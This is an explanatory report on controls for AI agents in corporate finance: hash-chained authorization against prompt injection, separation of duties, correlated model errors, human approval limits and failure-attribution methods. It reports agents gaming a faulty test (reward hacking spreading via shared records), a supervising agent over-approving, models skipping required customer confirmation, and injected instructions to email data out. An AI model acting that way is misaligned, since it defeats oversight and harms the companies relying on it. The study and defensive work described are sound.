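Corporate work often involves several steps that must happen in a fixed order, and *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to authorise the whole sequence. In its example, a control agent coordinates work on a financial report and a data agent fetches figures from company databases. The paper addresses injection attacks, in which someone hides an instruction, such as an order to email data to an outsider, in material that an agent will read. An ordinary access check may let that email through because the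 employee's login is valid and the permissions cover sending email.

In one system, a member of staff authorises a list of instructions in advance. Each instruction contains a hash of the next, so a signature at the start of the list fixes all the steps and their order. This hash chain restricts what the agents can do next, unlike the hash chain in an audit log, which protects a record of past events.

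A program then verifies the signature and releases one instruction at a time. The language model proposes an action, such as a particular database query, and the program carries it out only if the details satisfy the current instruction. The program logs each step and blocks any action that is altered or out of order, including one the model proposes because of a hidden instruction.

Weng and colleagues report that the system reduced the success rate of attacks to near zero while performing acceptably on ordinary tasks. It would catch only some honest mistakes. The program would block a payment in dollars if the signed instruction specified 4,800,000 yen, but not if the instruction said only to pay the amount in the invoice record. The system would not catch the error in the acquisition memo, because the valuation agent was authorized to subtract the debts in the summary.

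### A complete record can leave the dispute open

In the August 2026 Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) objects to relying on such protocols. In Luitel's example, a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to that instruction. The agent may have used a general permission that the shopper granted weeks earlier.

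A bank, too, may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a framework to share what the shopper authorised.

Part of the objection has a technical answer. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records and a signed rule that is checked before any money moves. A rule against buying would block the order at the checkout. AP2 already provides some of this, but Luitel also points out that it does not decide who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. The AP2 specification describes how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but puts resolving the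 dispute outside its scope. On the panel that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Mandates and receipts cannot confirm or refute that argument because it is about what the liability rule should be.

A company is better placed than the shopper because it can require its departments to use the same task references and keep their records for the same period. Management can also decide which unit's budget covers a loss. The US standards agency NIST plans to start its work on agent identity with agents inside organisations, which have more control over the systems involved. With a signed limit in yen, the company could prove that nobody had approved 4,800,000 dollars. It would still need a rule for dividing the loss among shared services, accounts payable and treasury.

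Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to calculate such a division. They argue that nobody can assign responsibility among agents without provenance, and they define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(loss given what happened) − Pr(loss if that party's contribution is removed).

Each party's share is then proportional to κ, provided that the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and any remainder falls on the institution as a whole. This is the usual test of causation in numerical form, and it has the same weakness, as the yen payment shows. Either data fault was enough without the other, so κ is 1 − 1 = 0 for both shared services and accounts payable, while for treasury it is 1 − 0 = 1. Two of the three departments would therefore bear no share for their own faults. If the company thought that unfair, it would have to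 change the formula, because the calculation already assumes a complete record and better records would not change the result.

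## Do separate duties still protect when the preparer and the checker are agents?

Separation of duties should stop a wrong payment before it goes out, while logs and provenance records help a company explain it afterward. Accountants keep four duties apart: preparing a transaction, approving it, paying it and recording it. A clerk who could both pay and record could send money to a friend and enter it in the books as office supplies. When different people hold these duties, a thief needs an accomplice, who may refuse or report the attempt. A second person may also notice an honest mistake that the first overlooked.

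Separate duties protect against fraud only if the preparer and the checker have separate interests and something to lose, and against error only if they don't both make the same mistakes. It isn't safe to assume that agents meet either condition.

### Clark and Wilson's rules

David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned this practice into rules for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while businesses care more about preventing fraud and error in their records. These are their main rules, apart from a requirement to keep a log.

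| Rule | Application to the yen payment |
|---|---|
| Only approved programs may change protected records | No agent can edit the supplier file directly |
| The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which records | The invoice agent may save invoices but not release payments |
| A responsible person confirms that the list separates duties | Nobody may both add suppliers and release payments |
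| The system verifies each user's identity | Each agent needs its own login |
| Whoever approves a program may not run it | The engineer who approves the payment program cannot make payments |
| A program that takes in unchecked data must turn it into a valid record or reject it | The program that saves invoices rejects one without a currency |

The last rule is especially relevant to agents because a language model's output is unchecked data, however confident it sounds. The default to dollars in the yen payment did neither, since it produced a correctly formatted record with false content.

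Clark and Wilson recognised that whether a computer's records match the outside world cannot be checked from inside the computer. Separate duties help because if one person places the order, another records the delivery and a third enters the invoice, a false record from one of them should conflict with the others. But this works only if each record comes from a separate observation. If an invoice agent fills gaps in the invoice by copying from the purchase order, the three-way match partly compares the order with a copy of itself.

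The security specialists Nash and Poland later pointed to a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. They also discussed dynamic separation of duty, in which a user's permissions depend on what that user has already done. For example, a clerk may prepare some payments and approve others, but never approve one they prepared. This kind of rule compares user names, and relies on two names belonging to two people who think independently. A company can start a second copy of an agent under a new name in seconds, and the two copies would satisfy the rule even though they share the same misconceptions.

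### Shared accounts

Even comparing user names fails if several agents log in through one account. Companies often give software a shared service account because it is easier to maintain than separate ones. If the invoice agent and the payment agent both log in as "finance-automation", the payment system treats them as one user preparing and approving the same payment. It must then either block every payment or stop applying the rule. KPMG warns that shared accounts also weaken the audit trail, since an investigator can't tell from the user name which agent acted.

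A single agent with too much access causes the same problem. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that the biggest risk from finance agents is their authority, rather than their tendency to make things up. An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments has powers that companies have kept separate for decades.

The remedy is fairly inexpensive. In *When AI agents interact with each other* (de Boer, 2026), a partner at PwC Netherlands recommends giving each agent its own identity and listing it in a central catalogue with its purpose, permitted tools and a responsible business owner. Separate identities let the payment system detect conflicts, but they do not make the agents' judgments independent.

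### Permissions that conflict only in combination

In a hypothetical case from PwC, commissions exceeded the margin on a deal, but every access review passed because the conflict existed only across platforms. The same could happen with payments if one agent had permissions that conflicted only across platforms.

| Platform | Permission | Why the platform's own review passes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier file | Change bank details | The agent cannot pay anyone from here |
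| Accounting system | Prepare payments | The agent cannot change suppliers here |
| Bank portal | Release payments under 10,000 dollars | The agent cannot prepare payments here |

Together, these permissions let the agent redirect a supplier's money to another account and send it. Each platform's administrator could truthfully report that the agent had no conflicting duties on that platform.

Splitting the permissions for a payment among three agents does not help if the second and third act on any request from the first, because the first can still bring about the whole payment. A company therefore has to count the permissions an agent can reach through others as well as its own. For each agent, the company can list the other agents that carry out that agent's requests without an independent check, add their permissions to the agent's own, and search the combined list for pairs that no single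 agent should hold.

The orchestration layer complicates this search because it can change who handles what. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), a joint body of five American accounting, auditing and finance associations, publishes a widely used internal control framework. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) names routing rules that create conflicts of duty as one of the main risks of letting agents coordinate work. It recommends simulating each routing change before it takes effect and requiring several people to approve it. An annual permissions review could miss a conflict that lasted a week.

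### Agents that approve each other's requests

An agent that can refuse requests may still approve too many. In Anthropic's shop experiment, the supervising agent approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. KPMG warns that an agent focused on finishing its task may rationalise another agent's inaccurate output. Two agents can also regularly approve each other's work without either breaking a rule against approving its own.

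People are reluctant to join in fraud partly because they fear the consequences. Experiments with programming agents suggest that rule-breaking can spread among agents with little resistance. Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

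Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Others could read a record of their teammates' submissions, in which an automatic check had marked each one "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, and many mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. Of those who saw only honest work, 4 percent cheated.

A comparable case in finance would be an agent that splits a $15,000 invoice in two to stay under a $10,000 approval limit. If the system marks both halves "approved", other agents that read the payment history may take splitting as normal practice, even if no agent intends fraud.

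In one experiment, catching cheating gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 attempts to cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw an attempt in the record went on to cheat, even though the attempt was nearly always marked "rejected". Investigators need a record of refused attempts, but showing it to working agents may teach them how to cheat. A company can keep refusals in the audit log and leave them out of the history its agents read.

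It is unclear how far this applies to payments, because all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two.

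### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 5 percent of the errors that reach them. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. If the misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is

p² + r·p(1 − p),

where p is the share each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one check says nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. With r = 0.5, the result is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6 percent.

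| Correlation r | Errors that both checks miss | Chance that the second check misses an error the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.36 | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If a company's agents prepared 1,000 faulty payments a year, two or three would get past independent checks, but about 26 would get past checks with a correlation of 0.5. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would still catch 95 percent.

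The last column shows how much the second check helps. At a correlation of 0.5, a checker with a 5 percent miss rate stops fewer than half of the remaining errors, although a manager who adds one may expect it to stop 19 out of 20.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Research on several tasks has found that different models often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation. This gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine models were worth about two independent ones.

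All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Such questions are often more ambiguous than whether an invoice is in yen, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed. A bigger limitation is that the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers.

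The same pattern appears in a test closer to contract review. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

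Models may also be too lenient towards their own work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models used as judges prefer their own output. A checker built on the same model as the preparer could therefore be less likely to recognise an error and more inclined to approve the preparer's work.

### Would a different model help?

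Using a different developer's model for the checker than for the preparer probably helps somewhat. Gorbett and colleagues tested how often pairs of models accepted the same false statement, using 15 models from five families. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, it was slightly higher for different families.

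The formula explains why the gain was so small. Each model accepted about a fifth of the false statements, so two models would often have been wrong together even if their errors were independent. Correlation matters more when misses are rare. With a miss rate of 5 percent, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the errors that pass both checks from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, or by about a quarter. That reduction is useful, but 1.5 percent is still six times the rate for independent checks. The estimate assumes that the same correlations hold for payment checks, which Gorbett and colleagues did not test.

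The developer's name is a poor guide to whether two models make independent errors. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs of models all came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. A company could therefore pay two suppliers and get nearly the same check from both.

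Adding a third checker makes it harder to predict how often every check will miss the same error. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that, for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. For example, if three checks each miss 5 percent of errors and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, between 0.25 and 2.6 percent of errors could get past all three. The company has to measure this share directly, by putting known errors through a test copy of the process and counting how many get past every check.

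Gorbett and colleagues offer an easier test for cases where nobody knows the right answer. A company could ask both checkers whether an invoice is in yen and, separately, whether it is in some other currency. If both answer "yes" to both questions, they must share a mistake. The test misses shared errors when each checker's answers are consistent, such as when both say that a yen invoice is in another currency.

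Using different models for the preparer and the checker does not help if both receive the same incomplete information. In the yen payment, any checker that saw only the numbers would report a match. In the acquisition case, a checker that read only the summary could not find the missing debt. Giving the checker the original documents would probably help more than replacing its model.

### Fixed rules outside the model

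A company can have ordinary code, rather than another model, decide whether a payment may go ahead. In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose that an agent should never hold standing authority to move money and should only be able to submit a proposal with fixed fields, such as the amount and recipient.

A separate program then checks the agent's identity, the limits on its authority, the company's current policy and any required approvals. If these checks pass, the program issues a signed permission that expires and works only once. The permission contains a hash of the proposal, so the agent cannot change the recipient afterwards. The program that executes the payment verifies the permission again. If the checking program lacks information it needs, it refuses the payment or sends it to a person. Each refusal includes a code for the rule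 that caused it, which is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

Gong and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones, using 36 invented attacks such as an excessive amount, a missing approval or the reuse of an old permission.

| Design | Attacks accepted, out of 36 | Legitimate requests accepted, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can execute payments directly | 36 | 8 |
| Orchestration layer checks the request first | 20 | 8 |
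| Separate program issues a single-use permission | 0 | 8 |

These figures show that the code does what its designers intended. The test used no live language model, and the rules covered the attacks, so a score of zero is unsurprising. The middle design is more informative, since many attacks succeeded even though the system made common checks first. It had no protection against changes made after the check or the reuse of an earlier approval.

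A rule that compares currencies would have stopped the yen payment. Because it doesn't rely on a model to detect the discrepancy, it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the agents. But a rule that compared only the numbers would have approved the payment every time. The people who write the rules can also share the preparer's misconception, as Citibank's three approvers did.

Gong and colleagues limit their proposal to controls that a company can express in code. The proposal doesn't cover most of the acquisition memo, because deciding whether a particular guarantee should reduce the price requires judgment.

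### Who may configure the agent

Fixed rules and model instructions both give power to whoever can change them. An employee who cannot approve payments might still be able to lower the confidence threshold at which an agent approves them. COSO therefore recommends that people who can configure AI settings not also have the authority to approve or review the output. This extends Clark and Wilson's rule that nobody may run a program they approved.

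COSO treats instructions, thresholds and data connections as controlled settings, with a version history and documented approval for changes. In its example, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of entries afterwards.

A confidence threshold would not have stopped the yen payment, because the two numbers matched exactly, which gave the agent good reason to be confident. The rule that filled an empty currency field with dollars was the more dangerous setting. Whoever set it probably saw it as a technical convenience, so a company should include such defaults among the settings that need approval from outside the team.

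### Relying on the output or redoing the work

COSO also distinguishes two kinds of human review that can look identical in an approval log. If an AI system matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them using only its output, the company is relying on the AI. If the system suggests matches and the control owner redoes all or some of them, COSO does not count this as reliance.

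When a company relies on AI for a control over financial reporting, COSO expects stronger evidence that the system works. The company should document the model version, instructions and settings, explain how it chose its test samples, and keep records of how staff resolved exceptions. The approver in the yen example read only the word "matched", so they were relying on the invoice agent, and the approval recorded in the log added no new information about the invoice.

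COSO's distinction is useful, but it overstates how much protection sampling provides. A control owner who redoes 5 percent of the matches has a 5 percent chance of examining any particular wrong payment. The other 95 percent of payments still depend on the agent alone. Sampling works better for measuring how often the agent is wrong. If 60 randomly chosen matches contain no error, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. To prevent a large loss, it needs to check every large payment.

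### How much time an approver has

Many companies would answer all these concerns by having a person give final approval. Whether that helps depends on how much the person can examine. Suppose a company makes 20,000 payments a month, or 1,000 on each of 20 working days, and one manager spends two hours a day approving them.

| Payments the manager reviews each day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 7.2 seconds |
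| The largest 100 | 72 seconds |
| The largest 20 | 6 minutes |

Seven seconds is enough to read a supplier's name and the word "matched". If opening the order and the original invoice takes three minutes, checking all 1,000 daily payments would take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six employees. The company would then lose much of the benefit of using agents.

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people are poor at finding rare errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. Probably fewer than 1 in 100 payments are faulty.

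Better AI can make a human reviewer less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality while they assessed job applications. Recruiters with better AI made less accurate assessments than those with worse AI because they put in less effort. This suggests that as an agent improves, the person checking it may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

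Another experiment is closer to the acquisition memo. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a business problem that the AI of the time tended to get wrong and gave it to management consultants, who had to combine financial figures with interview notes. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Current models might solve that problem, but executives will still read plausible memos whose mistakes they cannot see.

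### The moral crumple zone

An approver who cannot realistically catch an error may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system, protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

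One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was blamed largely on the operators. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. "Matched" misled the yen approver in much the same way. It recorded a step in the process, but the approver took it for a fact about the invoice.

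The concept does not excuse every approver. A manager who has six minutes and the original invoice but clicks "approve" without opening it has failed to do a check that was possible. A fairer test is whether a careful person, with the same screen and the same number of payments to review, would probably have caught the error. A company can find out in advance by adding harmless test errors to the approval queue and counting how many its approvers stop. If nearly everyone misses them, the design of the review is at fault. Regular test errors may also help approvers stay alert, because they would encounter errors more often.

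### Which payments a person should approve

The weaknesses of human review are mostly a reason to use it less often and more thoroughly. Six minutes of a manager's time might cost $10. For a $50,000 payment that the company could not recover, the review is worth its cost if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the loss. For a $200 payment, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 20.

A person can also do things that another model in the same chain usually can't, such as calling the supplier or asking the warehouse what arrived. A person may also be less likely to make the same errors as the models. Kohli estimated that human panels were equivalent to about four to six independent votes, roughly twice as many as the panel of models. But that estimate measures how independent people are of one another, so it is only indirect evidence about a person checking an agent.

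When a payment should be checked depends as much on whether the company can get the money back as on the amount. If a regular supplier would credit an overpayment against the next bill, a check the following week may be enough. A wire transfer to an unfamiliar recipient needs approval before it is sent, since even Citibank had to go to court to recover about 500 million dollars it had wired by mistake. Some actions that move no money also need prior approval, such as changing a supplier's bank details, which can misdirect every later payment.

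De Boer suggests a similar scheme, with human approval before high-impact actions, live monitoring for medium-risk work and later review for routine tasks. She counts all financial postings as high-impact. Having people approve every posting would bring back the seven-second review at 1,000 payments a day. She separately suggests requiring approval above a set financial exposure, which is more practical for payments. The company then has to watch for agents that split payments or keep them just below the limit.

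Ordinary code should enforce the approval, because agents may not follow an instruction to ask a person first. In the simulated checkout system, some models skipped the customer's confirmation and still completed the payment. The approval screen should show the original documents and compare the key amounts, in this case a payment of $4,800,000 and an equipment order of about $32,000. The company should record what the screen displayed and how long the approver had it open, because both help show whether the approver could have caught the error.

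## Which step caused the error?

When a wrong payment gets past every check, the company has to work out which step caused it and what to fix. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task in its current form in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and published Who&When, a collection of failed runs that others use to test their methods.

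### Decisive errors

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write out the definition behind Who&When. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. An investigator takes a failed run, corrects the action at step i, leaves everything before it unchanged, and lets the later steps follow from the correction. Call the resulting run τᵢ. Step i is a decisive error if

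Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τᵢ) = 0,

which means that correcting this step alone turns failure into success. Several steps in one run can meet the condition. By convention, the investigator names the earliest:

i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }.

The acquisition memo is an easy case. If the contract-review agent had included the 45 million dollar debt in its summary, the valuation agent would have subtracted 165 million and reached the right price. Correcting the valuation agent's subtraction would also have worked, but the omission came earlier, so it is the decisive error. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the same rule, cautions that the other steps may still contain errors.

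The yen payment is harder. The company lost money because at least one of two records was wrong, the payment agent did not compare the amount with the order, and the approver did not look beyond the word "matched". As a formula,

loss = (S or I) and P and A,

where S is the fault in the supplier record, I the fault in the invoice record, P the payment agent's missing check and A the approver's. Correcting one fault at a time gives these results.

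| Fault corrected | Faults that remain | Does the company still overpay? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier record (S) | I, P, A | Yes |
| Invoice record (I) | S, P, A | Yes |
| Payment agent's check (P) | S, I, A | No |
| Approver's check (A) | S, I, P | No |

The payment agent's step is the decisive error because it came before the approver's. By this test, neither shared services nor accounts payable made the decisive error, although nobody would have paid in dollars without their mistakes. The definition of a decisive error applies the usual test of causation to a log, so Thompson's objection to that test applies here unchanged.

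The answer also depends on what the investigator counts as correcting a step. The invoice agent left the currency empty and then reported a match. If correcting its step includes changing the report to "currency missing", even an approver who read only the report would probably have stopped the payment, and the invoice agent's step would be the earliest decisive error. A finding should therefore state both the step and the correction it assumes.

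### When a checker misses the error

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The paper uses this rule in TraceElephant, its collection of failures, published in April 2026. In its example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to catch such inventions misses it. The paper attributes the failure to the verifier because the run could still have succeeded until then.

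Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, instead look for the earliest step that introduced a relevant error nobody later corrected, and they still choose that step if a verifier missed the error. One of their cases, like the yen payment, involves a misread unit. An agent planning a trip treated nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later steps fixed a separate mistake in the budget but kept the wrong hotel total. The annotators attributed the failure to the agent that had misread the price.

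For the yen payment, each rule leads to a different party.

| Rule | Step in the yen payment | Unit or person |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Who&When) | The payment agent prepares the payment without comparing it with the order | Treasury |
| Earliest uncorrected error (LongRCA Bench) | The supplier-data agent lists dollars as the currency | Shared services |
| Earliest point at which failure is inevitable (TraceElephant) | The approver approves | The approver |

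None of these rules attributes the error to accounts payable, which received an invoice in yen and lost the record of its currency. If a company had not chosen a rule before the loss, it could expect each department to argue for a rule that cleared that department.

Chen and colleagues' missed-check rule helps find controls that do not work. But it requires a list of who was supposed to check what, and in the yen case the currency check may not have been assigned to anyone. The rule also tends to place the error with whoever acts last before the money leaves. This is often a person who has a few seconds to review a payment marked "matched", a position Elish called a moral crumple zone.

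*EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents on robot laboratory tasks, explicitly attributes a failure with two causes to the earlier cause that would have been enough alone. Given the missing checks, either wrong record would have been enough, so this rule attributes the error to the supplier record because it is older. The choice between the two records depends only on their dates. If someone had changed the supplier's currency after the invoice arrived, accounts payable would be held responsible, even though the two mistakes would be the same.

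A company can answer the two questions separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of an error, where the run first went off course in a way that led to failure, from the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. An incident report with a field for each would show that the wrong currency began in two departments and that treasury was the earliest place where one correction would have stopped the payment.

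### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to count causes that the simple test misses. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), they define a party's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party.

The loss depended on the payment agent because its check alone would have prevented the overpayment. No other change is needed to create that dependence, so k = 0 and its degree of responsibility is 1. The same is true of the approver.

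The loss did not depend on the supplier record, because the empty invoice field would have produced a payment in dollars anyway. If accounts payable had entered yen in that field, the supplier record would have been the only reason for paying in dollars, and correcting it would have prevented the loss. One other change was needed, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2. The calculation for the invoice record is the same with the two departments swapped.

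These numbers show how close each fault came to being decisive. They are not shares of the loss, and here they add up to 3. A degree of 1/2 also doesn't mean that shared services was half as careless as treasury or had a 50 percent chance of causing the loss. If a third record had also been enough to trigger payment in dollars, all three would have a degree of 1/3. A department's number can therefore fall because a colleague made the same mistake, which is reasonable for a measure of dependence but odd for a measure of fault.

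### The Shapley value

To divide a loss among faults in shares that add up to 1, a company can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players. The investigator imagines the faults occurring one after another in every possible order. In each order, one fault completes the set of conditions needed for the loss. A fault's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it is the one that completes the set.

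Four faults can occur in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. In the order P, A, S, I, for example, the faulty supplier record completes the conditions for the loss, because both checks are already missing and only one wrong record is still needed. The later fault in the invoice record makes no difference.

| Fault | When it completes the loss | Orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier record (S) | Third, after P and A | 2 | 2/24 = 1/12 |
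| Invoice record (I) | Third, after P and A | 2 | 2/24 = 1/12 |
| Payment agent (P) | Third, after A and one record (4 orders), or last (6 orders) | 10 | 10/24 = 5/12 |
| Approver (A) | Third, after P and one record (4 orders), or last (6 orders) | 10 | 10/24 = 5/12 |

A record added last can never complete the loss, because the other record is already enough to complete it. The two records receive such small shares because either could replace the other, while the loss required both the payment agent's failure and the approver's.

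The value gives all 24 imaginary orders equal weight, regardless of what actually happened first. It also ignores how easy a fault was to avoid. The approver gets 5/12 whether the screen showed the original invoice for six minutes or a single word for seven seconds.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on how the investigator lists the faults. If shared services and accounts payable were one department with one fault, "wrong data", the loss would require all three remaining faults, and each would get 1/3. The data side would be assigned a third of the loss instead of a sixth, even though the same records were wrong.

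Or suppose the investigator adds the default rule that let the system fill in dollars. A rule that stopped payments with missing or conflicting currencies would have prevented the loss, so the default is a necessary condition too. There are now 120 orders, and the default, the payment agent and the approver get 3/10 each, while the two records get 1/20 each. Treasury's share falls from about 42 to 30 percent, although treasury did nothing different. The arithmetic is exact, but choosing which faults to list is a judgment, and the people who make it may have an interest in the result. Whether to charge departments according to these numbers is a separate decision.

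### What each party could have foreseen

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, and make blame depend on what a party knew before acting. Hu and colleagues build a similar condition into their formula, which counts a party's causal contribution, κ, only if the party could have foreseen the harm. The standard is what a well-informed party in that role should have anticipated, so a department that kept no documentation could not defend itself by saying it knew nothing.

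The shares, including the remainder that falls on the institution, add up to 1. Hu and colleagues assign that remainder to bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or incident response but didn't. Inside a company, that body would be whoever divided the checks between treasury and accounts payable.

In the yen payment, κ is 0 for both wrong records, so foreseeability matters only for treasury and the approver, whose κ is 1. Treasury should have foreseen currency mistakes, a known risk of paying foreign suppliers. A well-informed approver would probably also expect some payments to be wrong, and so meets the foreseeability condition too. The condition therefore protects an overloaded approver less than it seems to, because a person can foresee that errors will occur without being able to spot this one in seven seconds.

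The definitions also don't determine the institution's share. Treasury and the approver must have equal shares, but they could have 1/2 each, leaving nothing for the institution, or 1/4 each, leaving it 1/2. Hu and colleagues define the institution's share as whatever remains, so requiring the shares to add up to 1 can't fix the scale, though they say it does. Someone has to choose the institution's share, and it may be the most contested number.

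κ is also hard to measure, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes it directly. They trained monitors to watch agents at work and predict whether a run was about to fail. On four sets of tasks, the monitors did better than chance and better than a language model without special training.

That result shows that a program can estimate the risk of failure during a run, but not that it can estimate how the risk would change without a given party. One of the warning signs in the web-browsing tasks was an explicit error message, which predicts failure without causing it. Hu and colleagues concluded from another sign, a badly aimed search, that a tool's developer had failed to set limits on searches. The monitor produced the warning, but the conclusion about the developer was their own judgment. They also leave foreseeability to human judgment, which seems right, though it means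 the final share is only partly calculated.

### How often models find the right step

A company could give the whole log to a language model and ask which agent and step caused the failure. Researchers test this by comparing the model's answer with the answer of people who read the same log. In the original Who&When tests, which used failures from 127 agent systems, the highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

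Chen and colleagues suspected that missing information explained part of this. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. They judged that in at least 21 percent of the 184 cases, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. For TraceElephant, they ran three agent systems on research questions and software repairs, recorded everything each agent received and produced, and kept the 220 runs that failed. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then searched the records for the cause of each failure.

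| What the model had | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, but not the correct answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full record and the ability to re-run steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The full record nearly doubled the number of failures in which the model identified the step that caused the error. This is the best experimental support for logging inputs as well as outputs. Re-running added about seven correct identifications across 220 failures. Early errors were the hardest to find. In one system, the model located 8 percent of errors in the first third of a run and 52 percent of those in the last third. This is a problem for finance, where a wrong supplier record may go unnoticed through many later steps.

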